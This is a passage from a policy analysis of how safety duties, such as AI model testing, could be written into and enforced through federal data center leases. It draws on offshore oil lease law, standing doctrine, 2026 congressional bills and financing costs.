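The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs offshore oil leases, has let outsiders sue over lease terms since 1978. Anyone with a "valid legal interest" that a breach may harm can sue the lessee, and the government too if it is responsible. They must normally give 60 days' notice to the Interior Department, the state and the alleged violator, but can sue immediately if the breach is an imminent threat to public health or safety. Nobody can bring a separate case while the Attorney General is diligently pursuing the same breach.

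A law for data center leases could copy these provisions, but Congress cannot give everyone standing. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit company had wrongly labeled thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not recover damages for those labels because the company had not sent their reports to any business, even though Congress had created a right to sue. Congress could give state governments the right to sue, or let private people collect a share of the penalties owed to the federal government, which is how whistleblowers get standing.

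The offshore law does not prevent Interior from agreeing to weaken a lease. To address this, Congress could borrow from Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law that lets the government change defense contracts without getting anything in return. Before using that law for a large financial commitment, the government must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days while Congress is in session. Congress could require the same notice and delay for any waiver of a safety duty, whatever its cost. Under *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a committee could not veto the waiver by itself, but the delay would give Congress time to pass a law blocking it and opponents time to object.

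| Way of treating the duty | Can DOE omit it from a new lease? | Can DOE waive it quietly? | Can others sue if DOE ignores a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency chooses to include it | Yes | Often, in practice | Probably not, unless the lease gives them the right |
| Statute requires it but does not mention lawsuits | No | The statute may restrict this, but enforcing the restriction is difficult | Probably not, because of the Astra ruling |
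| Statute requires it, demands notice of waivers and authorizes lawsuits | No | No, unless DOE breaks the law | Yes, if they have standing |

None of the 2026 bills discussed here appears to come close to the last version for AI safety. The closest thing to a security term is an amendment to the annual defense bill by Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, that would bar Chinese-built components from data centers on military bases. Mother Jones' *Trump's Push to Build Data Centers for the US Military* (2026) describes it as the only provision regulating these data centers in the House Armed Services Committee's version of the bill. American circuit board makers, who could gain business from the amendment, praised it (Quesada, *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components*, 2026), but no comparable industry supports a duty to test models.

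The House passed its defense bill, but the American Subcontractors Association's *FY 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* predicted that the two chambers would not vote on a compromise until after the midterm elections. It is unclear whether the final text will include the Mills provision.

The committee's version of H.R. 8800 left out a proposal by Representative John Garamendi, a California Democrat, that would have given Congress more oversight. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026) would have required the Secretary of Defense to certify, at least 90 days before signing any data center lease, that the project posed no risk to national defense. The Secretary would also have had to describe any limits on commercial use of the computers and assess the supply chain. Annual reports would have covered security incidents and whether the department was considering a "kick out" clause.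 The proposal did not require model evaluations or let anyone sue, but its 90-day notice would have given Congress a chance to ask for a safety term before the Secretary signed a lease.

Other members of Congress want to keep data centers off federal land. Representative Rashida Tlaib's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would ban building and operating them there. Representative Maxine Dexter's November bill would require Congress's approval for data centers on Forest Service and Interior Department land. If a developer built on land the government had sold or transferred without that approval, the land could return to public ownership, according to TechRadar's *New US bill seeks to block data centers from federal forests*. Returning the land resembles the Raker Act's remedy, but the bill does not appear to cover the DOE and military sites.

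The Senate has passed a bill that could make later enforcement harder, though the House has not yet approved it. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, approved 62 to 33, would restrict the cancellation of permits already issued, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Before the vote, the Center for Western Priorities, an advocacy group that opposes the bill, found that a developer could be paid 25 to 50 percent of what it had spent if a changed permit stopped its project, as Common Dreams' *Analysis Warns Bipartisan Senate Permitting Bill Would Lock In Trump-Era Data Center* (2026) reports. For a developer that had spent $25 billion, that would be $6.25 billion to $12.5 billion. The published descriptions of the bill concern permits, and it is unclear whether a lease would count as one. Even if it did not, a data center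 also needs permits, so shutting one down might become more expensive for an agency.

The next Congress will be more skeptical of these projects. Senator Catherine Cortez Masto, who is due to lead the Senate energy committee, is working on a bill about data centers on public land, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed a bill, they would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto. They might do better to attach a safety term to a defense bill he wanted to sign.

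### Financing costs and bidders

Each additional party that can enforce the terms can also interrupt the project. A lessee in a dispute with DOE can settle with DOE, but if Ohio, an auditor and local residents can all enforce the same duty, the settlement may not end the dispute, and a bank will charge for that risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed third-party enforcement in the Astra case, where it urged the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling that had let the county sue.

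Outsiders may also invoke a safety duty for reasons other than safety. In a poll cited by American Journal News, 72 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their own community. Someone who mainly objected to the noise could use a late safety evaluation to try to close the site.

According to Mother Jones, the Army made a similar argument against the Mills amendment, calling the ban on Chinese components "unworkable" and claiming that it would drive away more than $1.3 billion in private investment. This is weak evidence about outside enforcement, because the Army was defending its own program and replacing components costs money even if nobody sues. A state's right to enforce a test costs the lessee little if the developer takes the test, although the bank must still consider the chance that the developer won't.

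Offshore oil provides some evidence on the other side. Mobil and Marathon paid $156 million for their North Carolina leases in 1981, three years after Congress let outsiders sue over lease terms. But an oil company has to lease where it expects to find oil, while a data center developer can often choose private land.

The cost of these rights would depend on how broad they were. If they added a quarter of a percentage point to the interest on $25 billion of debt, the lessee would pay an extra $62.5 million a year. An agency could keep the cost down by giving the right to one state, requiring 60 days' notice except in an emergency, and letting the state seek only a court order requiring the developer to perform the test. The lender would then have to assess only one additional enforcer, which could not demand billions of dollars in damages or end the lease.
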